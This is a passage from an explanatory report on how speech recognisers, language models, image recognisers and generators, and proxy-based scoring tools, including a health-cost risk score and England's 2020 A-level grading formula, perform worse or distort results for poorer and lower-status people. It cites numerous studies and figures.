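A low ratio between groups' error rates can also make a bad system look fair. Wav2Vec2 had the smallest ethnic gap, at 1.58, because it was poor for everybody, and it got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong. *Classist Tools* found its clearest class effect in the same family of recognisers. Wav2Vec2's overall error rate on Fair-Speech was 32.15%, compared with 4.73% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, so a gap found in 2024 may be a poor guide to current products.

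Wav2Vec2 turns sound directly into letters, whereas five of the nine systems have a newer design that passes the sound to an LLM. The LLM uses patterns learned from written text to work out what the speaker probably said. Ginjala and colleagues examined whether this would hurt people whose speech is further from standard written English, and found that it did not widen the racial gap. Granite-Speech-8B, which uses an LLM, had the smallest gap of the reasonably accurate systems.

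That is reassuring about pronunciation, but people reading set sentences use the sentence's grammar rather than their own. A model that favors "we were" is more likely to transcribe a mumbled "we were" correctly, but it may also write "we were" when someone actually says "we was". Using set sentences therefore rules out vocabulary as an explanation, but also excludes much of what distinguishes working-class speech in ordinary conversation.

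*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examines problems with Fair-Speech. Men had far higher error rates than women, and several groups of non-native speakers did significantly better than average. Some groups contained too few speakers for a reliable comparison. The study excludes the noisiest recordings from its experiments because a recogniser may fail on them whoever is speaking.

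*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 speech recognisers on unscripted phone conversations from India, a collection of 536 hours in 15 languages from 36,691 people. Differences by income were small, with slightly higher error rates for richer speakers. The researchers suggest this may be because richer people mix languages more within a sentence. For Gemini 3 Pro and Sarvam Audio, two of the best systems, error rates varied by less than 2% across income groups.

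Language and place mattered far more. Average error rates ranged from about 4% in the northern district of Nainital to 44% in Mannarakkat in the south. Sarvam Audio, the best system overall, had error rates of 5% for Hindi, 20.9% for Bhojpuri and 24.8% for Maithili. Bhojpuri and Maithili are both spoken in Bihar, one of India's poorest states, so a national average by income could miss a disadvantage for many poor people. But poverty does not explain the overall pattern well, because error rates were also high in Kerala, which is comparatively well off. The amount of training data in each language probably matters more. Error rates were highest for people who had moved. Speakers of Chhattisgarhi living in Tamil Nadu, far from their home region, had error rates of 55% to 65%.

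Bhogale and colleagues may also have removed part of the class effect before measuring it, because they discarded recordings with low sound quality and many contributors had cheap smartphones and poor connections. Even among the recordings they kept, Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 13.42% for the clearest quarter and 23.44% for the least clear. A poorer caller can therefore get a worse transcript because of their phone, even if the system isn't biased against their accent.

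Noise can also widen an accent gap. When Ginjala and colleagues added moderate background noise to recordings from another collection, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate rose from 7.8% to 11.3% for Indian-accented English but did not rise for Canadian speakers. The researchers compared accents and ethnic groups in these tests, but the same could happen to a kitchen porter with a strong local accent who dictates a message at work.

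### When software scores a speaker

According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), some employers use AI to transcribe job interviews and score the answers on clarity, keywords or sentiment, and schools use it for reading tests. An accent can lower these scores in two ways. The recogniser may get words wrong, so the scoring program assesses something the speaker didn't say. A model that processes sound directly may also give a lower score because of the accent itself, even if it recognises every word correctly.

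*Lost in Transcription* (2026) found that errors in automatic subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content.

*VIBE* (2026) measured how much the answers of models that take in audio directly shifted with the speaker's accent. In a check on 24 speakers with different first languages, answers shifted most when the models gave advice (average score 8.25) and least when they reviewed job candidates (1.97).

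*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) also examined the advice that three speech models gave to speakers with six English accents. When an LLM compared the replies, no accent did significantly worse than mainstream American English overall, but the results varied by model. LFM2-Audio's replies to Southern British speakers scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness than its replies to Eastern Europeans, while Qwen3-Omni's scores differed by only 0.14 between accents. The models were about equally polite to everyone, so rudeness would not alert a user to less useful advice.

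None of this is direct evidence about class, since a Polish surgeon and a Polish cleaner may both have an Eastern European accent. Findings on regional accents within a country are closer to direct evidence, because listeners often associate those accents with class. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) found that British screening models more often misclassified people with a South Yorkshire accent as having more severe cognitive decline. South Yorkshire is a former coal and steel area, but its doctors and solicitors can have the accent too. To separate accent from class, researchers would need to compare speakers from the same town who have different jobs or schooling.

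A study of written dialect comes closer to isolating prestige. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes an experiment by Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji, who adapted the matched-guise technique, a 1960s method in which people rate recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents. Abdullah and Orji wrote 260 sets of sentences, each set expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They then had ten models judge the writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and measured how strongly each model linked the writing with words such as "reliable" or "shady".

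Earlier work had compared only two American varieties of English, which differ in both racial association and prestige. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin are both associated with Black speakers, but the first has more prestige, so a difference in how models treat them is hard to attribute to race. The experiment found that models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. However, a dialect's prestige does not reliably indicate the writer's class, since many educated Nigerians also use Pidgin.

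### Can a model write like a poorer person?

LLMs also write on people's behalf, for instance by finishing a post or drafting a reply. In work on Reddit posts, Bassignana and colleagues found that models exaggerate class differences in word length. They also tested a much wider range of features and added captions from YouTube videos.

Neither site records its users' status, so the researchers inferred it from topics. They searched for discussions of poverty, benefits and frugal living to find the lower-status group, and for pastimes such as golf and sailing to find the upper-status group. On Reddit, they kept only people who had posted or commented at least ten times, in at least three of the chosen forums. They collected 1,988 posts and 472 video captions from the lower-status group, and 1,689 posts and 622 video captions from the upper-status group.

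The researchers gave the first 25 words of each text to Gemma 3, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3 and GPT-5 and asked for the rest. In one prompt they only requested a completion, in another they also asked the model to match the style, and in a third they added the writer's status. They then compared the completions with the original texts on 94 features, such as pronouns, sentence structure, text length and how concrete the words were.

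On Reddit, 31 of the features differed significantly between the two groups of human writers. Lower-status writers used more pronouns, verbs and adverbs, which usually indicates a less formal style, and the models followed that pattern. Asking the models to match the style made little difference. Stating the writer's status had more effect, but sometimes in the wrong direction. With the status stated, Mistral and Qwen wrote longer texts for upper-status writers, whose real posts were shorter than those of lower-status writers. *The AI Gap* also found that upper-class users wrote shorter chatbot prompts. The same two models reversed a real difference in how many words appear only once in a text.

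The paper also reports that models imitate upper-status style better, but the evidence is one small follow-up experiment with Gemma and the Reddit posts. The researchers gave the model between 20 and 80 words of each post. With 80 words, its writing was closer to the upper-status originals than to the lower-status ones, but the extra words otherwise made little difference. This would fit the kind of text that quality filters favour, but the experiment needs to be repeated with other models.

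The groups may also not represent classes, since rich people can be frugal and working-class people can play golf. The researchers say they measured style, which the topic should not affect, but someone asking for help with a debt will naturally write "I" more often than someone comparing golf clubs. As a check, they confirmed that the upper-status posts were harder to read, as earlier research on income had found. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, at 7.18 against 7.04 on a scale of American school grades.

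### Surveys with simulated people

Some social scientists now use LLMs in place of human participants. They give a model a description, such as a 45-year-old cleaner on a low income, and treat its answers as a guide to what such people would say. Bassignana and colleagues argue that their findings cast doubt on this practice, particularly in studies that examine language style.

Suppose a housing charity asks a model to write 500 accounts by tenants behind with their rent. If the model uses shorter words than real tenants do, a researcher studying the accounts will overestimate how simply poorer people write. The charity couldn't apply a standard correction, because models exaggerate some differences, reverse others, and don't all make the same mistakes.

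The experiment did not test opinions, so a model that writes a poor imitation of a cleaner might still predict correctly how cleaners would answer a yes-or-no question. Researchers would have to check its predictions against real answers, which is hardest for people whom surveys already miss, such as the precariat, few of whom answered the Great British Class Survey online. These are also the groups for which researchers are most tempted to use simulated respondents.

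## Do image systems recognise the homes of poorer households?

Few photographs come with a record of what the people in them earn, so for years nobody could check whether image recognition worked less well in poorer homes. Dollar Street, a photo collection that records household income, made this possible. Tests on it have repeatedly found lower accuracy for the poorest homes. It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from the systems, because many of the collection's labels are open to dispute.

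### Photographs with an income attached

Anna Rosling Rönnlund created Dollar Street at the nonprofit Gapminder to show how people live at different income levels. Photographers took pictures of ordinary things such as beds, stoves, soap and toothbrushes in homes around the world. The version that many researchers use has 38,479 images from 63 countries.

Each photo comes with the household's country and its estimated monthly consumption. *Predicting Economic Welfare with Images on Wealth* (2022) explains that the team preferred consumption to income because families can save or borrow, which makes spending a better guide to their long-term standard of living. The team estimated consumption partly from what families reported and partly from indirect evidence, such as jobs and assets. It adjusted the figures for household size and local prices, so that a dollar buys roughly the same amount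 everywhere. The estimates range from $26.90 to $19,671 a month, and most studies call them income.

### Soap, toilet paper and bathrooms

*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) was the founding study of this question. It tested five commercial services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and one model trained on public data, using 20,455 photos of 117 kinds of item. A photo counted as correctly recognised if human annotators judged that at least one of the system's top five guesses matched the label. All six systems did worse on poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500.

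All six systems guessed food when shown a photo of soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month, and their suggestions included cheese, bread and a burger. For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, IBM's guesses included "soap dispenser". Errors like mistaking soap for food matter to blind people who use a phone to identify objects, one of the applications DeVries and colleagues mention.

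Four years later, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Bridging the Digital Divide*, found a similar pattern in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images to text. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. Training on 400 million captioned images adjusts both networks so that an image and its own caption get similar lists. If the image's list is a and the text's is b, their similarity is:

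similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

To identify an object, a program compares the photo with sentences such as "This is a photo of a toilet" and picks the most similar one. On Dollar Street, photos from the poorest quarter had an average similarity of 0.233 to their correct labels, compared with 0.250, 0.257 and 0.256 for the other three quarters, from poorer to richer. The main gap was therefore between the poorest quarter and the rest.

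These seemingly small differences had a large effect in a search test. If the collection had 100 photos of toilet paper, the researchers took the 100 images with the highest scores for "toilet paper" and counted how many showed toilet paper. CLIP found 86.5% of the toilet paper photos from the richest quarter and 7.3% of those from the poorest. Across all topics, it missed 86.5% of photos from the poorest quarter. The test magnifies the gap because only a fixed number of images are selected, so a slightly lower score can exclude a photo.

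The gap also appears when systems label whole rooms. *Digital divides in scene recognition* (Greene, Josyula and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,200 Dollar Street photos of bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms, all without people. It first tested six older networks that choose from a fixed list of scenes. For 27% of the photos, the top five guesses included a label that would be offensive for somebody's home, such as "slum", "jail cell" or "landfill". Such labels were much less likely for the homes of higher-income families.

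The researchers also tested GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that can write descriptions of images, and added photos from Airbnb. The table groups the results by the Human Development Index, which combines a country's income, education and life expectancy.

| Country's development | Correct, Dollar Street | Vague answer, Dollar Street | Offensive label, Dollar Street | Correct, Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
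| Low | 43% | 37% | 3% | 79% |
| Medium | 56% | 34% | 2% | 80% |
| High | 79% | 15% | 0.6% | 81% |
| Very high | 91% | 5% | 0% | 82% |

GPT-4V gave far fewer offensive labels than the older networks, but it often answered "room" or "dwelling" for poorer homes. That may reflect uncertainty or a deliberate policy of avoiding insults. The accuracy gap almost disappeared for Airbnb photos, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. Hosts choose their photos to attract guests, so a listing in a poor country may look much like one in a rich country.

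In a separate test, Greene and colleagues used CLIP to compare the photos with 20 positive and 20 negative words, such as "joy" and "grief". Photos of richer homes matched the positive words more closely. The effect was modest. Family income and national development together explained about 16% of the variation on Dollar Street.

### Why a toothbrush can be hard to recognise

DeVries and colleagues suggest that image systems miss some toothbrushes in poorer households because the home has no bathroom. The toothbrush may be an ordinary plastic one, but a model that has learned mostly from toothbrushes beside sinks has fewer clues when one is hanging on a kitchen wall.

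Households may also use different objects for the same purpose. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that people clean their teeth with chewing sticks or their fingers as well as with plastic brushes. Dollar Street sometimes labels a photo by what the object is for, so a photo of charcoal from a Malawian home with $84 a month is labelled "toothpaste". Photos labelled "refrigerator" include pots used to keep things cool, and "toilet paper" can be grass, leaves or newspaper. A system that answers "charcoal" for the Malawian photo has recognised the object correctly, but the test counts the answer as wrong.

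Estimates of how often labels don't match their photos vary. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, the mismatch rate averaged 38%, but AI models did most of the identifying and may have made more mistakes with poorer homes. In *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023), human annotators rejected 18.1% of the labels they saw. The researchers then showed the disputed photos to people in several countries. People from the region where a photo was taken disagreed with its label about as often (49.1%) as people from elsewhere (46.8%), so outsiders' ignorance of local objects doesn't explain the disputes.

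Describing objects by function narrows the gap between richer and poorer homes. When Nwatu and colleagues searched for phrases such as "object that provides a place to sleep" instead of "bed", the gap typically shrank by 6 percentage points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a newer model. These searches also found fewer correct images overall, but the result suggests that part of the measured gap comes from testing systems on object names.

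Training data is another cause. *Culture Affordance Atlas* lists 100 objects that appear rarely in Dollar Street, such as calabashes and earthen pots. ImageNet, a standard training collection, has categories for eight of them, and 34 are missing from all seven collections checked. Many collections began with a web search for pictures matching a list of English words. DeVries and colleagues show that a search for "wedding" or "spices" in Hindi brings up visibly different photos from the same search in English. Collectors who ask people directly for photos can also miss objects. In one project that Nwatu and colleagues describe, photos of stoves were scarce at first because some contributors didn't think of their own cooking equipment as a "stove".

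### Appearance and photo quality

CLIP's accuracy was 25.7 percentage points lower for the low-income group than for the high-income group. Gustafson and colleagues tested whether worse photos of poorer homes could explain the gap, and found almost no correlation (below 0.05) between an image's resolution and whether models recognised the object in it. The number of training images in a category did not explain much either.

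To look for other explanations, annotators compared about 14,000 photos with three typical images of the same item and marked what was different, from a list of 16 factors such as colour, shape, texture and lighting. The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each factor:

error ratio = (share of errors with the factor − share of all photos with it) / share of all photos with it

If annotators marked dark lighting in 10% of all photos but 20% of the misclassified ones, dark lighting would have an error ratio of 1. A factor that made no difference to the error rate would have a ratio of 0.

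Texture had the highest ratio for low-income homes, at 1.7. Annotators marked it in 10.2% of photos from low-income homes and 2% of those from high-income homes. Partly hidden objects and darker lighting were also strongly associated with errors in poorer homes. In richer homes, the main problem was small objects.

A further test supports the explanation that texture causes the errors, which the association alone doesn't prove. A model trained to rely less on texture recognised 29.3% of the low-income photos marked for texture, compared with 25.2% for a standard model. Lighting is harder to interpret because a dark photo may be badly taken or may accurately show a room with one small window and no electric light. Resolution is also a poor measure of blur or glare, so the study rules out only part of the photo-quality explanation.

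### How far income can be separated from country

In the groups that Gustafson and colleagues used, 56% of the low-income photos came from Africa and none came from Europe, so a comparison between poor and rich homes is also largely a comparison between continents.

Three studies help separate the effect of household income from that of country. DeVries and colleagues repeated their test on 2,221 photos from India alone, and accuracy still tended to rise with income. When Greene and colleagues tested GPT-4V on Dollar Street, a country's development no longer had a significant effect once they accounted for family income, although both income and development mattered for the older networks. Nwatu and colleagues found that photos from poor homes in Nigeria, Colombia and India tended to resemble one another more than they resembled photos from rich homes.

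On the American Airbnb photos, GPT-4V's accuracy ranged from 80% in lower-income counties to 91% in higher-income ones. This is evidence against explaining the gap only by differences between countries, but the comparison uses the income of the county rather than the household. The poorest Americans are also unlikely to list rooms on Airbnb.

Income therefore seems to matter in its own right, but its separate effect is hard to estimate with precision because Dollar Street has so few homes. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) counted 289 households, each with many photos. All 45 Canadian images come from one family, so a single home represents the whole country.

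### What English-only filtering does

Developers often train models such as CLIP only on images with English captions. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of this by training versions of SigLIP, a Google model similar to CLIP, on three selections from the same web collection. The first had only English captions, the second had captions in all languages, and the third had the same images as the second but with the captions translated into English. Each model processed 10 billion image–caption pairs, and the researchers trained three models on each selection to check that the differences were not due to chance.

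| Test | English captions only | All languages | All languages, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, accuracy | 48.5% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Dollar Street, gap between lowest and highest incomes | 32.5 points | – | 27.4 points |
| World landmarks, accuracy | 43.8% | 46.2% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, accuracy | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.2% |

With English captions only, the model recognised 29.9% of items in homes below $200 a month and 62.4% in the richest group. Using translated captions from around the world cut that gap by 5.1 points, or about a sixth. This is good evidence both that English-only filtering harms recognition in poorer homes and that most of the gap has other causes. Some of the narrowing may also reflect worse recognition in richer homes, because accuracy fell on photos from North America and Europe.

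The English-only models scored higher on ImageNet and COCO, two standard tests based mostly on Western photos. A developer who relied on those tests would therefore have chosen the English-only data, which worked less well for poorer homes.

As a compromise, Pouget and colleagues propose training on the translated worldwide data first, then briefly on English captions. This raised accuracy on landmarks from 44% to over 45.5% without lowering it on ImageNet. Training in the opposite order gave a worse trade-off. However, the landmark figures don't show how much of the benefit to poorer homes remains after the final stage, because a model might still recognise landmarks but no longer recognise household objects such as a charcoal stove.

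Developers often use CLIP to filter training data, keeping images that it scores as matching their captions well. Since CLIP gives lower scores to correctly labelled photos from poor homes, the filter is likely to discard more of them. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that filtering with CLIP reduced the cultural diversity of the training data. When they expanded a largely unfiltered collection from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs, their largest model's accuracy on Dollar Street rose only from 51.4% to 52.6%, although they report that differences in error rates between groups shrank.

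### Has the gap narrowed?

Meta's DINO models, which learn from images without captions, offer the best evidence of progress. *DINOv2* (2023) reports a 31.7% difference in performance between high- and low-income homes, and *DINOv3* (2025) reports 23%. Both cite the method in *Fairness Indicators*, which sorts homes by income by dividing the natural logarithm of monthly income by three and rounding the result. This puts the boundaries between low, medium and high income at about $90 and $1,800 a month. DINOv3 did about equally well on the medium and high groups, so its remaining weakness is mainly with very poor homes.

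The improvement may be smaller than those figures suggest. DINOv2's drop between Europe and Africa was 25.7% in the 2023 paper but just over 17% in the 2025 paper, where the new model's drop was just over 14%. The two evaluations evidently differ, so the income figures may not be comparable either.

Other recent results are less encouraging. *SigLIP 2* (2025) reported that accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2% between two models of the same size, but found little or no improvement when it broke the results down by income. *STAMP* (2026) found that better models improved results for every income group, but more for richer homes. Its 1,600 photos came from homes with monthly incomes of $210 to $1,841, so they exclude the very poorest.

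Recognition in poorer homes has improved, but there is no consistent evidence that the gap between poorer and richer homes has narrowed much. Users can recover some accuracy by adding details such as location to a prompt, a method that *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* (2024) explores. Most of these tests examine models used as components of larger systems. The only chatbot model tested, GPT-4V, is three years old, and there appear to be no published results by household income for the leading chatbots of late 2026.

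### How image generators picture poor and rich places

Photographs show economic position clearly enough that researchers use satellite images to map poverty. Image generators have learned some of the same associations between appearance and wealth. In *GeoDiv*, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026) prompted four open models (FLUX.1-dev and three versions of Stable Diffusion) for pictures such as "a photo of a house in Nigeria". The prompts covered ten subjects and 16 countries and produced 160,000 images. Another AI model rated each scene's apparent wealth and upkeep on scales from 1 to 5.

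Images of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked poorest and most worn, while those of the United States, Britain and Japan scored highest. The road was dirt or gravel in 77% of the pictures of cars in Nigeria and paved in 85% of those in the United States.

A lower average for Nigeria than for Japan is not in itself a mistake, since Nigeria is a poorer country. The stronger evidence of stereotyping is the lack of variety within each country. Basu and colleagues measured this with a formula from ecology:

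diversity = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1)

Here K is the number of possible ratings and H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the images are spread among them. With five wealth levels, diversity is 0 if every image has the same rating and 1 if all five ratings are equally common. An even split between two levels gives 0.25. None of the four models produced images covering a country's full range of wealth, so a student who asked for several Nigerian houses would get little sense of how much living conditions vary in Nigeria.

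The automated wealth ratings agreed fairly well with local people's ratings (a correlation of 0.76), but the researchers could not recruit raters for Nigeria, which had some of the most striking results.

There is less evidence about people. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) found that viewers tended to associate women in images from neutral prompts with higher socioeconomic status, but they agreed so little that the result is weak. For *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025), Alsudais asked DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview to show people of 206 nationalities doing everyday activities. Traditional clothing appeared in 28.4% of the images, including some where it would have been impractical. Impractical sportswear was linked to region and national income.

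This is only indirect evidence about class, because traditional dress is not a sign of poverty. Some generators rewrite a user's request before drawing, which can introduce a stereotype. One of the two models often added the word "traditional", which appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten requests behind images with traditional clothing and 16.6% of those behind other images.

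## What goes wrong when a model predicts a proxy for need or merit?

More varied training data would help a speech recogniser with regional accents, or an image model with charcoal stoves. It helps much less when the model's target variable, the quantity it learns to predict, is only a proxy for what its users care about. A hospital that wants to know who needs care has records of what past care cost, and an employer that wants good workers has managers' ratings. If poorer people received less care or lower ratings for reasons unrelated to need or merit, a model can disadvantage them even if it predicts the records perfectly.

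Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. The first loses pay for every appointment and lives two bus rides from the clinic, so she skips some visits and her care costs $3,000 a year. The second has a car and a salaried job, sees a specialist whenever he needs one, and his care costs $6,000. The hospital offers extra nursing to anyone with a predicted cost above $5,000. Even if a model predicts both costs exactly, only the second patient qualifies. Adding thousands of patients like the first to the training data would not change this, because their care also costs about $3,000.

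### Medical spending as a measure of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this problem in a commercial product. American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. The tool in the study predicted a patient's total medical cost for the next year from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital studied automatically put forward patients with scores above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

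The researchers had the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

As a forecast of cost, however, the score was almost unbiased. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Statisticians call a score R calibrated across two groups for an outcome Y if, at every score, the average outcome is the same in both:

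E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

This was roughly true when Y was cost and false when Y was illness, because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A hospital that compared only average costs would have missed this gap, because Black patients cost more overall ($8,442 against $7,540). They were also sicker, by more than their costs implied.

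The study's best-known estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation that swapped healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the score was meant to predict, data that would not have been available when the prediction was made, so 46.5% is better read as a measure of the problem than as a forecast of what an improved model would achieve.

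Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own, each to predict a different target. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
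| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients still accounted for about as much avoidable cost, which is what a care-management programme can hope to reduce. Doctors' judgement helped less. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health.

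The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The manufacturer worked with the researchers to replace the cost target with an index that combined cost and health, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

This study examined race and did not measure income, but poverty is part of its explanation for Black patients' lower costs. Although all the patients had insurance, the researchers cite earlier work showing that poor patients use less care even when insured, because of transport, working hours, childcare or not knowing when to seek help. They also cite causes specific to race, including discrimination by doctors and distrust of the health system, and the data could not separate these from the effects of poverty. Poor White patients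 may well have received scores that were too low, but the results don't show by how much. Poverty may also sometimes raise costs, and therefore scores. Black patients in the study had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, and people who put off cheap care can need expensive care later.

### The formula that graded A-levels in 2020

In England, ministers cancelled the 2020 A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to estimate the grades students would have got. It used a statistical formula rather than machine learning, but this raised a similar problem because the formula used a school's past results as a proxy for what its current students could do.

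Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes the method. Teachers submitted a grade for every student in each subject and ranked the students from best to worst. For all but small classes, the formula used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades. It started from the school's recent results in the subject, then adjusted them if the current class had done better or worse than earlier ones at GCSE, the exams that students take at 16. For each grade, the predicted share of the class getting that grade or better was:

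P = c + r(q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's past students who got that grade or better. The shares expected for the current class, q, and for past classes, p, come from the national relationship between GCSE and A-level results. The proportion of students with GCSE records, in the past or current classes, whichever is lower, is r, so the adjustment shrinks if records are missing.

In Ofqual's worked example, 6.7% of a school's past students had got an A*, the top grade. Based on GCSE results, 6.5% of the current class and 5.2% of earlier classes were expected to get one, and r was 0.89. The predicted share was therefore 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or 7.9%. That is about three students in a class of 35, so the top three in the teachers' ranking got an A*. The same calculation gave 96.9% of the class at least an E, the lowest pass, so the student ranked 35th failed, whatever grade the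 teacher had submitted. A last step set national grade boundaries, which could change the grades of students close to them.

If nobody at a school had got an A* in recent years and the current class had similar GCSE results, the predicted share of A*s would be zero. An outstanding student there could get one only if that last step happened to help. After a consultation, Ofqual also decided that the formula would ignore any trend of improvement in a school's results, because it thought including trends risked unfairness. An improving school's predicted grades therefore still reflected its weaker years.

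### Why small classes gained

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a few students take a subject. As Ofqual's *Fairness in awarding* (2020) explained a week before results day, any statistical model is unreliable with very small numbers, so small classes would rely much more on teachers' grades. Ofqual measured class size as an average that gives extra weight to the smaller of two numbers, the current entry and the total past entry:

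n = 1 / (0.5/n_current + 0.5/n_past)

If n was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. If n was above 15, only the formula counted. Between 5 and 15, the two were mixed. For a school with six students now and 12 in its past records, n is 8, and the teachers' grades would count for (15 − 8)/(15 − 5), or 70%.

This mattered because teachers had graded generously, giving an A or A* to 37.7% of entries, whereas the final figure was 27.6%. Students in small classes kept more of those high grades. Among schools offering Latin, 72% had a class small enough to use teachers' grades alone, and the share of A and A* grades in Latin was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction. In psychology, where 8% of schools had such small classes, it was 0.5 points above. Private schools tend to have smaller classes and are more likely to teach subjects like Latin.

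| Type of school or college | A or A*, 2019 | A or A*, 2020 | Change at A or above (points) | Change at C or above (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 | +2.3 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Selective state | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 |
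| Other | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 | +5.0 |

Private schools gained most at the top grades, but comprehensives started much lower, so their proportional increase was nearly as large (10% against 11%). At grade C and above, comprehensives gained slightly more than private schools. The colleges, which often teach large classes, had the smallest rise in top grades of the main school types, at about 1.5%. Ofqual points out that some of these differences may reflect changes in who took the exams, and its table does not isolate the effect of the small-class rule.

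### What the regulator found about poorer students

Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) divided students into three equal groups using an official index of child poverty in their neighbourhoods.

| Socioeconomic group | C or above: 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Formula, 2020 | A or above: 2019 exams | Teachers' grades, 2020 | Formula, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 72.6% | 85.0% | 74.6% | 20.0% | 31.4% | 21.0% |
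| Medium | 77.2% | 87.7% | 78.2% | 24.0% | 35.8% | 24.6% |
| High | 80.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% | 27.6% | 39.7% | 28.3% |

These figures can support opposite conclusions. Compared with teachers' grades, the formula cut the share of students with at least a C by 10.4 points in the poorest group and 8.3 in the richest, which looks like a bias against poorer students. At grade A, the richest group lost slightly more. But compared with the previous year's exams, the gap between richest and poorest at grade C narrowed from 7.7 points to 6.4. Which comparison is fair depends on how far one trusts teachers' grades. Ofqual cites research that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students by more than others. In its main report, it also acknowledges findings that high-achieving students from poor backgrounds may get predictions that are too low.

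The analysis probably leaves out most private pupils, the group with the largest rise in top grades, because its neighbourhood data come from a national database that mainly covers state schools. A comparison that included them might look less favourable.

Ofqual argued that some schools had graded more generously than others, and that accepting every teacher's grade would have penalised students whose teachers had been strict. According to its *Executive summary* (2020), accepting those grades would also have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7% to 13.9%. In a test on 2019 results, the formula came within one grade for over 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. Ofqual found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. In its tests on individual subjects, the strongest socioeconomic effect was in GCSE history, where schools with more poor White pupils got predictions that were slightly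 too high. Ofqual also said that the formula was meant to avoid widening existing inequalities, not to reduce them. In the consultation, 89% of respondents had supported its aims.

Much of this defence is sound for averages. But accuracy to within one grade does not help a student who needs an A for a medical degree. The formula also set 39% of grades below what teachers had submitted, and students could not change the result by pointing to their own work. Other people's records affected their grades, just as neighbours' defaults can lower a loan applicant's score.

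Results came out on 13 August 2020, and students protested. Four days later, the government and Ofqual withdrew the calculated grades because the public had lost confidence in them, not because a new analysis had found bias against poorer students. Students kept the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020), so the private-school students who had gained from the small-class rule kept their gains. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, a later official study, cites evidence that socioeconomic background did not influence that year's grades.

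### Predicting who will succeed

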